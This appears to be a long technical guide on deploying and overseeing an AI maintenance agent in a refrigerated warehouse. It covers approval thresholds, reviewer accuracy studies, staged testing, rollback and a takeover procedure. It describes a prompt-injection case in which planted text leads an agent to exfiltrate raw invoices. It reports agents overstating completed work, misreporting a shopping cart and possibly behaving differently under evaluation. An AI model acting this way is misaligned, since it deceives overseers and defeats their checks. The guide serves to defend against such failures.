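4. Could someone notice a wrong action and undo it before it did serious harm? If so, the agent may act under supervision. If not, it needs approval.

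Whether an action should need approval depends partly on whether it is safe to wait. A robot that restarts beside a person could injure them within seconds, too fast for a supervisor to stop it. Approval works well there because the robot stays still until someone has checked the aisle. When a charging room is overheating, waiting causes the harm, so approval is the wrong safeguard.

| Action | Worst plausible result | Can someone undo it in time? | Self-affecting? | Arrangement |
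|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cold-store setpoint from 3 °C to 2.5 °C | Slightly higher power bill | Yes | No | Preset limits |
| Start a defrost with the air at 3 °C | Air warms by 0.5 °C | Yes | No | Preset limits and the checking program |
| Choose which robot charges next | One robot runs short | Yes | Slightly, because robots carry the agent's cameras | Preset limits, with a weekly count of inspections |
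| Send a new motor setting to two robots | Both stall on the ramp | Yes, in 15 minutes each | No | Supervision |
| Restart a stalled robot where someone may be working | Injury within seconds | No | No | Approval |
| Order a $6,000 compressor | Wasted money | Not once the supplier ships it | No | Approval |
| Lower the fleet's return level from 20% to 10% | Half the fleet runs flat during a shift | Probably not | Slightly | Approval |
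| Raise the cold-store alarm from 5 °C to 6 °C | Food spoils without warning | Only if someone notices | Yes | A technician makes the change |
| Reset the refrigeration controller to factory settings | Setpoint and alarm threshold disappear | Only with a saved copy | Yes | A technician does it |
| Stop the chargers when their room overheats | Fire, if nobody acts | No | Yes | Automatic cut-off |

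The charging order is an exception to the first question. The owner accepts that it slightly affects the agent's cameras, and the weekly count shows whether the agent is neglecting any inspections.

Whether an action counts as reversible should also depend on how long it takes to undo. A technician can restore any motor setting, but restoring it on all 40 robots takes ten hours, so the table allows supervision for two robots but not for the fleet. Any action the designer did not foresee should need approval until someone has classified it.

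### Whether a person can respond in time

For a person to prevent harm, there must be enough time to detect the problem, reach someone who can deal with it, decide what to do, and do it before the harm occurs. *Human Factors*, from the British offshore-industry body Step Change in Safety, describes a similar analysis for high-priority alarms, which compares the time needed to detect, diagnose, plan and act with the time available.

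Suppose a faulty charger starts to heat the charging room at night. The air is at 25 °C and warms by 2 °C a minute, and the batteries must not charge above 45 °C. The air will reach that limit in (45 − 25) ÷ 2 = 10 minutes.

| Part of the response | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detecting: the alarm sounds at 29 °C | 2 |
| Reaching the on-call technician by phone | 5 |
| Deciding, after a look at the readings and cameras | 3 |
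| Acting: logging in and stopping the chargers | 2 |
| Total | 12 |

By then the room is at 49 °C. Even if the agent detects the heat and asks permission to stop the chargers, it has to wait for the same technician. The room needs an automatic cut-off. If set to 35 °C, it would stop the chargers after five minutes, and the technician could investigate afterwards.

By day a technician might be a minute away, which cuts the total to eight minutes and narrowly passes the test. But if the technician is up a ladder and everything takes 50% longer, the total is back to 12 minutes. The designer should therefore base the calculation on a slow but plausible response, and should not assume a steady rate of heating, because a burning battery heats up faster and faster.

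Without cooling, the cold store takes two hours to warm from 3 °C to its limit, so the same 12-minute response leaves plenty of time. But a real response can take much longer. At Merrimack Valley, about 33 minutes passed between the pressure rise and a technician shutting the regulators.

### Whether a person can keep up

A designer also has to account for the time that reviews take. If the agent makes 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift and each takes three minutes to check properly, reviewing them all would take 12 hours. The two day-shift technicians have 16 working hours between them, so they would have four left for repairs. If only 20 proposals needed approval, reviewing them would take one hour.

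Control rooms have had this problem with alarms for decades. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift at one Esso plant, or about 12 a minute. The same page cites a guide by EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, that sets a benchmark of no more than one alarm every ten minutes, on average, in steady operation. The guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The control-system maker Emerson lists a looser target of under 12 alarms an hour for each operator, with action needed above 18.

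| | Per hour | In an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA benchmark for alarms | 6 | 48 |
| Emerson's action limit for alarms | 18 | 144 |
| Agent with 240 proposals | 30 | 240 |
| Agent with 20 proposals | 2.5 | 20 |

The comparison with alarms probably understates the work of reviewing the agent's proposals, because many alarms need only a known response, whereas the technician has to judge a diagnosis for each proposal. Even at the EEMUA rate, reviewing 48 proposals would take almost two and a half hours.

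Averages can also hide bad periods. Chemical Engineering describes a control room that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the limit of 18, but whose performance was unacceptable for long stretches. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate an operator can't manage. If the warehouse agent saved its 20 proposals for the shift change, the technicians would face a flood on an otherwise quiet day.

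Under the sorting rule, perhaps 200 of the 240 proposals need no approval because they are charging and setpoint changes within preset limits. If the other 40 belong to 20 repairs, the agent can present each repair as one plan, so the technician has 20 decisions to make.

### How often reviewers catch a bad action

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument and later research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated recommendation instead of seeking independent evidence. Reliable automation can make people monitor it less, since a technician who has approved 500 good proposals has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

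The best-known approval figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent that asks its user before it runs commands. Users accept 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. It is more telling that, according to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

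Anthropic also ran an experiment with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

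Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, and a technician responsible for a cold store would probably check more carefully. Still, the fall during a session is consistent with fatigue. People caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

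In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Better information seems to help reviewers. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw a short description of the next step approved 55% of these unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact command approved 43%, and those who saw the user's instructions and a full log approved 33%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence of the action, and approved 24%. It is fairly clear that showing more information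 helped. Rearranging it may not have, since the estimated effect ranges from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening.

The time available for each review also matters. Someone reviewing 240 proposals in an hour would have 15 seconds for each. The group with the short description took a median of 16 seconds per decision and approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people notice faults without being alerted to them. They gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced wrong code that passed the automatic checks. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking a technician "Are you sure?" would not help much. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.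 That suggests choosing approvers who know refrigeration over those who know the software.

People may pay closer attention for a short time after a failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

Making an agent's work easier to read does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. In the last, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People often defended a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process.

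| Reviewers | What got past them |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 86% of dangerous commands |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' participants | 61% of silent faults |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55% of unsafe requests |
| Hossain and colleagues, arranged by consequence | 24% of unsafe requests |

None of these people were technicians at an industrial site, so the percentages don't transfer directly, but they suggest how much protection an owner can expect from approval. If approval lets 24% of bad actions through, it cuts their number by a factor of about four, and if it lets 86% through, by a factor of 1.2. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives a figure of a similar order for low-integrity alarms, where an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. A site that claims more than that must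 treat the alarm and the response as a safety system under BS EN 61511, the British edition of IEC 61511. By comparison, the warehouse's pressure switch reduces risk by a factor of 100.

Approval is useful as one layer of protection, and probably works best when requests are few and each one matters. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual requests. People may have looked at the plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with. Either would be a reason to ask a technician to approve a whole repair rather than each step.

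### The KTH agent and the case against waiting

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit active AI control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. They also acknowledge that human oversight has weaknesses, since false alarms from an AI system can distract operators, and operators who rely too much on the system may miss problems it fails to detect.

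Designers of fast systems object that people answer too slowly or, as Anthropic argues, approve by habit. An intrusion-response agent from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm is a good test of the objection about speed. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built a software copy of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two simulated water tanks. They trained a controller to defend it against an intruder who wants to tamper with the tanks.

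Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic and chooses one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset restarts the target and gives it new login details and a new network address. Resets can also interrupt production, and nobody approves them first.

The intruder needs at least five steps: scan the network, scan a computer, break into it, learn how it controls the tanks, and tamper with a tank. At one step every 30 seconds, that could take as little as two and a half minutes. A technician who takes 12 minutes to respond would arrive too late. But the 30-second pace is a modelling choice, and a real intruder may move much more slowly, leaving people time to respond.

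Le and Stadler tested the agent against three attack strategies, with 20 runs of 50 minutes for each. The best version did nearly as well as one that could see everything the intruder did. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* notes that the agent relies on a model of the intruder's behavior to estimate how far the intruder has got. An unfamiliar attacker might therefore be harder to follow. Le and Stadler did not study other networks or kinds of attack.

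The agent's training also penalized interruptions. The agent lost 10 points for every 30 seconds a tank was corrupted and 3 points for each reset of a tank process. The researchers compared the agent with a simple rule that resets a process when the expected penalty for leaving it alone passes a threshold based on the reset penalty. If the threshold is 3 points, the rule acts once the chance of corruption exceeds 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. At a 30% chance, seven resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process.

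That could be a sensible trade for a water tank. But a reset carries a 3-point penalty whatever the tank is doing, and on real equipment the effect of a reset depends on the equipment's state, as it does for the cold store's slow-starting compressor. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints on an industrial testbed.

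Under the sorting rule, different resets need different levels of approval. The agent could restart a supervisory screen without approval, perhaps up to once an hour, because the PLC keeps the room cold in the meantime. A reset of the refrigeration process should go through the checking program, which has access to the air temperature, and a full reset should need a person's approval. Changing login details is self-affecting because they determine who can log in and stop the agent, so the technicians need an account that the agent can't change. Without the hourly limit, an attacker who learned which traffic triggers a reset could make the agent interrupt the plant repeatedly.

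An owner can review seven fixed actions in advance, but this is much harder when the agent writes its own commands. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), LLM agents propose recovery steps and translate them into commands. The framework's recovery rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of leading language models on their own, but this rate doesn't measure what the failures would do to a running plant.

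CISA's advice and the KTH design only partly conflict, because CISA asks operators to limit unsupervised control, and a short list of pre-approved resets is a limit. The agencies' caution is better justified for process resets, because nobody has yet shown that the agent can make them safely. Letting the agent act alone, as the designers propose, makes more sense for restarting a screen or blocking a connection, where a few minutes may matter and a mistake would do little harm. A useful first step, suggested by Help Net Security, is to display the probability that an intruder has broken into each machine, which leaves the decision to a person.

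### What an approval request must show

An action can look harmless and still complete something the owner forbade. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

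The warehouse could have the same problem after a fan repair. Suppose the agent asks a technician to load a settings file into the refrigeration controller, and it made that file several steps earlier from an old test copy with the alarm set at 8 °C. The prompt "Load saved settings?" would give the technician almost no useful information. The first four rows below apply Hossain and colleagues' design principles, and the other two follow from the time test and the question of whether the action can be undone.

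| What the request shows | Example |
|---|---|
| The owner's rule, word for word | "The cold-store alarm stays at 5 °C." |
| The exact change | Setpoint: 3 °C, unchanged. Alarm threshold: from 5 °C to 8 °C |
| The combined consequence | The file comes from a test copy. After loading it, nobody will get a call until the air reaches 8 °C |
| The evidence, including gaps | Links to the steps that produced the file and to the PLC's readings. No record of why the test used 8 °C |
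| The deadline, and what happens without an answer | Expires at 15:00. The present settings stay |
| How to undo it | Reload yesterday's settings from the log machine |

The agent should not write the summary that the technician reads before approving a change. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant read in an agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. At the warehouse, the gateway could fill in the exact change from the command it received, and the log machine could supply the history. The gateway must also apply the approval only to that command. If the agent changes a value afterwards, or the air warms by two degrees while the request is waiting, the technician has to decide again.

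A clear summary can mislead if it is wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the program that traced the history missed 11% of violations, so a request without a warning might still be unsafe. The summary also had no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each format. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing such chains step by step.

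The technician also needs a way to check the equipment without relying on the agent. CISA recommends training staff to validate an AI system's output with other sensors and their own senses. After a fan repair, for example, the technician might listen to the unit in person.

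## Testing the agent, widening its authority and taking back control

An owner can learn how much checking an agent needs only by watching it work, so the agent should first run where its mistakes can't damage anything. CISA advises operators to start on equipment built for testing, move to more realistic equipment outside production, and only then test in the working plant. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent access and autonomy in steps, and taking some back after failures.

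### Five stages

The thresholds below are suggestions for the warehouse.

| Stage | Entry condition | What staff measure | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | A full list of what the agent can write and of the faults to test | Wrong diagnoses, refused commands, unsafe results | Any unsafe result means a redesign |
| 2. Real controllers, simulated process | 300 varied simulated cases without an unsafe result | Delays, wrong units, behaviour after a restart or lost connection | A command that worked in simulation fails on the real controller |
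| 3. Alongside staff, without acting | The same cases passed on real controllers | Proposals that technicians would refuse, faults the agent misses | One dangerous proposal |
| 4. Acting on one machine | Three months of proposals, none dangerous; every technician has practised a takeover | Changes that people reverse, sensor disagreements, trips of independent protection | A protection trip, or a change nobody can explain |
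| 5. Acting on the site | Three months on one machine, then on a few more | The same, plus peak power and queues for chargers | As in stage 4, or one new fault on several machines |

In stage 2, which engineers call hardware in the loop, the cold store's actual PLC receives simulated temperatures and sends its commands to the simulation. This can reveal mistakes that a pure simulation would miss. For example, the PLC might store temperatures in tenths of a degree and read a command of "3" as 0.3 °C.

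Stage 3 uses live data, but nobody sees what the agent's proposals would have done. If the agent proposes a defrost at 2 p.m. and the staff wait until 4 p.m., all its later proposals respond to the staff's decision. A high rate of agreement with technicians is also less reassuring than it looks, because the agent and the technicians may have missed the same fault.

A robot is a better first machine for stage 4 than the cold store, because a stalled robot blocks only one aisle. But a shortage of chargers won't show up with only one robot, so stage 5 needs its own measurements.

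The Australian Signals Directorate warns that LLM agents may behave differently during evaluation. Staff should therefore keep taking the same measurements after each stage ends and look for changes in behaviour when the agent gets real authority.

### Faulty sensors, missing data and conflicting orders

Almost any agent can handle a normal day, so the simulated cases should include sensors that stick, drift, swap labels or switch units. None of the models in the RISE sawmill test identified a drifting sensor, so there should be several drift cases at different speeds.

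When data is missing, the right response is often to do nothing. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an agent must predict a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The chiller's power reading has been zero for days because the machine is off. The agent should answer that it has too little data, and a confident forecast counts as a failure.

Tests should also cover conflicting orders. For example, a ticket might read "keep robot 12 off the charger until someone inspects it", while the agent's standing instructions are to keep every robot above 30%. The agent should leave the robot off the charger and ask a technician. In *AssetOpsBench*, agents failed to ask for clarification in about 10% of cases. When helper agents could ask the main agent questions, one model's task completion rate rose from 59% to 66%.

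Testers should also word each case in several ways. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes rephrasing the request, renaming a machine, expressing "last week" differently and adding irrelevant details. If an agent diagnoses a fault on "Chiller 6" but misses it when the same machine is called "Unit-CHX-06", it hasn't understood the fault.

### How little a clean record proves

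Suppose the agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The owner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When no trial fails, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

At 50 changes a day, a 1% failure rate means one failure every two days.

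| Trials without a failure | Time needed at 50 a day | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows at 50 changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Less than a day | 9.5% | About five a day |
| 300 | 6 days | 1% | One every two days |
| 3,000 | 2 months | 0.1% | One every 20 days |
| 55,000 | 3 years | 0.005% | One a year |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

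The trials must also be independent. If a tester runs 30 cases ten times each, and the agent always gives the same answer to the same case, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials. Simulation can easily supply thousands of varied cases, but the bound then applies only to the simulated building. If every case has mild weather, testers learn little about how the agent would behave in a heatwave.

Testing several versions of an agent can also make the chosen one look more reliable than it is. Suppose developers try 14 versions of the agent's instructions, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one will do so is about 50%. The developers should run a fresh set of trials on the version they choose.

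Most failures will be minor, such as a robot charging later than it should. Staff should count dangerous failures separately, but these are rare, so a clean record is even weaker evidence about them. That is a good reason to rely on fixed limits and independent protection, which work however often the agent fails.

### Why a new version restarts the count

The 300 trials tested one combination of model, instructions and tools. A small change to any of them can alter the agent's behaviour a lot. In *AssetOpsBench*, GPT-4.1 completed 65% of tasks when it called specialist agents one step at a time, but 38% when it had to plan all the steps first. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a maintenance system whose agreement with a set of fixed rules rose from 0.68 to 0.91 after its designers changed the prompt. An equally small change could make an agent worse.

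Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt probably changes very little, and an owner might put off a security fix if it means a strict restart and another three-month wait. But nobody can reliably calculate how much of the old record applies to the new version. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the tests in stages 1 and 2 overnight, run the new version beside the old one for a few days, and then release it to one machine. The failure count still restarts at zero, but the old record remains useful evidence about the gateway and the fallback, which haven't changed.

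A supplier that hosts the model may update it without telling the warehouse, so the contract should name a fixed version and require the supplier to give notice before changing it.

### Benchmarks for maintenance agents

AssetOpsBench, mainly by researchers at IBM, is a benchmark, or shared set of tasks for comparing agents. Its 141 tasks are based on records from four chillers and two air-handling units, and require agents to find sensor data, match faults to sensors, forecast readings and prepare work orders. GPT-4.1 had the best score in the main comparison, 65%. Another model reached 66% when helper agents could ask questions. All of these models are now old. In 881 recorded runs, Patel and colleagues found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed and 160 in which it recovered poorly from an error.

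*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks, and finds that failures cluster where agents must count records, combine sources or trace how machines relate to one another. A maintenance agent needs to trace these relationships to work out which robots share a power supply.

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 tasks involving engines, motors, bearings, gearboxes and lithium-ion cells. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. Most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order. In a test of unfamiliar equipment, the completion rate fell from 84.1% to 42.7% when agents moved from bearings to motors. *PHMForge* does not yet cover cooling systems, so its scores may not hold in a cold store.

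Li and colleagues write that, in studies of industrial adoption, an agent typically needs about 85% accuracy before it works unsupervised. This seems far too low for an agent that can change settings. At 50 changes a day, an agent with 85% accuracy would get seven or eight wrong.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests newer models on finding the causes of 59 faults in cloud software from saved records. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 47%. In a separate Artificial Analysis test of office work (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 51%.

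| Benchmark | Best score in the sources above | Main gap for a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, 141-task version | 66% | Uses stored data, so nothing physical responds to the agent |
| PHMForge | 80.8% | No cooling systems |
| ITBench-AA | 47% | Diagnosis of software faults only |
| Artificial Analysis's office test | 51% | No physical equipment |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the tasks and scoring differ. *ITBench-AA*, for instance, gives no credit for a run that misses any of a fault's causes. None of these benchmarks seems to test whether an agent loosens its own alarm, deletes a log entry or leaves equipment in a dangerous state. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) also measures how efficiently agents diagnose a simulated appliance, which matters because an unnecessary test on real equipment could mean stopping a healthy fan.

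An agent's high score on public test tasks may not carry over to new ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which every team used the same language model. The organisers scored each entry on 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones involving unfamiliar equipment. In the half of the contest about carrying out plans, the team with the highest public score fell from 72.7% on the public tasks to 45.5% on the hidden ones, equivalent to a drop from eight correct tasks to five. Public scores did not predict hidden scores across the 13 teams (correlation −0.13), though 13 teams are too few to be conclusive. In the half about making plans, scores fell by 11 points on average, but the 20 teams stayed in roughly the same order.

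Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which adds another source of error. In a check on 40 AssetOpsBench tasks, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts 69% of the time, so the researchers chose a different model. A warehouse can avoid this by grading its own tests on the result, such as the final air temperature and the settings in the PLC.

### Controls while the agent runs

**Versioned configuration.** The site numbers each version of the configuration and saves it in a place the agent can't write to. Each version includes the model, its instructions, its permissions, the alarm thresholds and the PLC program. The log records which version was active for every action. CISA also advises giving the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.

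**Small first releases.** The gateway sends new motor settings to two robots first. How long it waits before updating the rest matters as much as the number of robots, because an hour's wait would catch little except immediate failures. If a bad setting gives each robot a 10% chance of stalling per shift, the chance that at least one of the two stalls is 19% in one shift and 88% over ten.

**Automatic return to the last good settings.** If either test robot stalls twice in a shift, the gateway restores that robot's previous motor setting. The gateway must then block further changes to the setting until a technician has checked it, or the agent may keep reinstalling the version that was just removed. Before restoring a saved version, the gateway must also check that it still fits the equipment. Otherwise it could install an outdated setting, much as AWS's address software installed an outdated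 plan.

The agent should not be able to edit the systems that monitor it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with system logs. A monitor can fail without anyone noticing, so it should send technicians a short message every morning, and they should treat a missing message as an alarm.

The monitor can detect a faulty cold-store thermometer by comparing it with a second one. If each is accurate to 0.3 °C, two healthy thermometers can differ by up to 0.6 °C, so the monitor could call a technician when they differ by more than 1 °C for ten minutes. If one thermometer drifts by 0.1 °C a day, this catches the fault soon after day 10, when the air is at about 4 °C and the food is still safe.

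### When restoring the settings is not enough

Restoring a saved version resets the agent's settings but does not reverse any changes in the equipment since the version was saved. Suppose the cold store's cooling coils gather 24 kg of ice a day, and each half-hour defrost can melt up to 7 kg. Four defrosts a day keep the coils clear. To save electricity, the agent cuts them to two, which melt at most 14 kg, so at least 10 kg of ice builds up each day.

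1. Ice builds up by 24 − 14 = 10 kg a day, so after ten days the coils carry 100 kg.
2. The monitor notices weak cooling and restores the old schedule of four defrosts.
3. Four defrosts can melt 28 kg a day, only 4 kg more than the coils gather. Clearing the backlog takes 100 ÷ 4 = 25 days.

The configuration looks correct throughout those 25 days, but the cooling stays weak. One long defrost would take about seven hours and warm the air from 3 °C to 10 °C, so the technicians would have to move the food first.

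Other changes can't be reversed at all. Cooling the room back to 3 °C doesn't restore food that spent a day at 10 °C, and if the screen looks normal, people may not realize anything happened. Lowering a battery's voltage limit doesn't repair a cell that has already overcharged. The old settings may also be wrong for new parts, such as a replacement fan that draws more current.

Each saved version therefore needs a short list of physical conditions for restoring it. For the defrost schedule, the list could be "coils free of ice, air below 4 °C, same fans as when we saved this version". If the conditions aren't met, a technician has to repair or stabilise the equipment first.

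### The takeover procedure

CISA advises operators to update their incident plans with ways to bypass or replace an AI system, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. Taking back control from the agent at the warehouse involves six steps.

1. **Revoke credentials.** Disable all the agent's accounts, end sessions that are already open and delete queued commands. Changing a password may not end an open session.
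2. **Freeze the configuration.** Save a copy of the current settings and logs, then block changes by every other program, including the nightly script. Restoring settings first would destroy evidence.
3. **Switch to the fallback.** Put the PLC on its fixed setpoint and the robots on their fixed charging rule.
4. **Check the real state of the equipment.** Use hand-held instruments and look at the machines, because the fallback may rely on the sensor that misled the agent.
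5. **Restore settings.** Compare the frozen copy with the last good version and restore only what suits the present conditions.
6. **Investigate.** Find out what the agent read, what it did and which safeguard should have stopped it. The agent then returns to an earlier stage.

If someone is in danger, the technician should stop the equipment before doing any of this.

#### A takeover minute by minute

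On a weekday afternoon, the agent is holding the cold store at 4 °C because electricity is expensive. At 13:50 a pallet damages the main thermometer's cable, and the reading drops by 2 °C. The PLC stops the compressor, and the air starts to warm by 1 °C an hour.

| Time | What happens | Real air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | The main thermometer shows 2 °C. The agent uses the spare power to run all ten chargers | 4.0 °C |
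| 14:00 | The thermometers have differed by 2 °C for ten minutes, so the monitor calls a technician. The agent has logged the second thermometer as faulty | 4.2 °C |
| 14:03 | The technician disables the agent's accounts and clears the queue | 4.2 °C |
| 14:04 | She saves the settings and logs and blocks further changes | 4.2 °C |
| 14:06 | She switches to the fallback, with a setpoint of 3 °C. The compressor stays off because the main thermometer shows 2.3 °C | 4.3 °C |
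| 14:10 | Her colleague measures 4.3 °C by hand and finds the damaged cable | 4.3 °C |
| 14:12 | She stops three chargers to make room for the compressor | 4.4 °C |
| 14:13 | She connects the PLC to the second thermometer, and the compressor starts | 4.4 °C |
| 14:28 | After its 15-minute restart, the compressor begins to cool the room | 4.6 °C |
| 14:40 | She compares the settings with the last good version. The saved charging schedule is out of date, so the robots stay on the fixed rule | Falling |
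| 15:00 | The investigation begins, and the agent goes back to making proposals only | Falling |

The technician had to stop the chargers because the agent normally staggers the building's loads, and nothing did so once she had disconnected it. Starting the compressor with all ten chargers running would have raised the total load to 160 kW, 10 kW above the grid connection's limit. With seven chargers running, the total is 145 kW, and those seven still supply more than the 20 kW that 40 working robots use.

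If she had trusted the fallback and stopped at 14:06, a separate thermostat that protects the food would have started the compressor at 14:35, when the temperature reached 4.75 °C. The total load would then have been 160 kW, which could have tripped the main breaker and stopped the cooling again. After the investigation, the site should limit the fallback to eight chargers, which keeps the total at 150 kW.

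At night the same fault would be harder to handle. If the call takes five minutes and the drive takes 40, the on-call technician arrives 55 minutes after the cable broke, when the air is at 4.9 °C. Even if she starts the compressor at once, the air passes 5 °C before the cooling resumes. The site could have the PLC follow the warmer thermometer whenever the two disagree. If that thermometer read 2 °C too high, the room would settle at about 1 °C, which is still safe for the food.

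### Keeping manual skill

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A technician who hasn't planned charging by hand in a year may forget that the chargers and compressor can overload the connection, and new staff may never have learned it.

CISA recommends that staff keep their skills up but doesn't say how often to practise. A sensible starting point is for each technician to lead a full takeover every three months, with an extra drill after any major change to the equipment or the agent. The site should count drills per person, because if six technicians take turns leading one drill a quarter, each leads a takeover only once in 18 months.

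Drill times can show whether the interval between drills is right. If a technician took 13 minutes from the alarm to restarting the compressor in March but 25 in June, three months is probably too long. Some drills should happen at night, with the on-call technician starting from home, and some should include a false reading so that people practise doubting what the screen shows.

The warehouse could also run without the agent for one day a month. Staff would practise ordinary work as well as emergencies, and the owner would learn whether the fallback can handle a full shift. If it can't do that on a quiet day, it won't be much use in an emergency. The electricity used on those days would give a fairer estimate of what the agent saves. The site would lose some savings on those days, and a busy site might avoid scheduling them in its peak season.

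## Judging a system against laws, standards and official guidance

Some rules apply to an agent however well it performs, so good test results don't settle whether an owner may switch it on. A law binds whoever it names, and inspectors and courts can enforce it. A standard is a technical specification that a company follows by choice, unless a law or contract requires it. Official guidance is advice, but after an accident a court may well ask why the owner ignored it.

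The most relevant laws are the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended both and postponed part of the AI Act.

| Rule or document | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | Law | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
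| EU rules for high-risk AI in machinery | Law | Not yet written; must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| US and UK workplace safety law | Law | In force |
| IEC 62443 (industrial cybersecurity), ISO 10218 (industrial robots), ISO 3691-4 (driverless trucks) | Standards | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| CISA's principles for AI in OT, December 2025 | Guidance | Published; voluntary |
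| The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Published; voluntary |

### The two guidance documents

CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent a plausible but false answer and an operator may act on it. At the warehouse, this guidance would rule out letting the agent decide whether a hot battery may keep charging.

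The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes selected data out to the AI system. The AI works on that copy and has no persistent connection back into the plant, so an attacker who takes over the AI can't use it to get into the plant. This suits an agent that only predicts failures, but an agent that changes setpoints needs some path back. For that agent, the closest match to the advice is a gateway that accepts one kind of command and checks each value.

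CISA tells owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. The warehouse agent spends much of its time keeping the building's load under 150 kW, which an ordinary program could do. Diagnosing an unusual fault from a ticket and a manual is a better use of a language model.

The second document comes from the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). It covers LLM agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the earlier principles for OT, so a plant owner has to adapt it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. People, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

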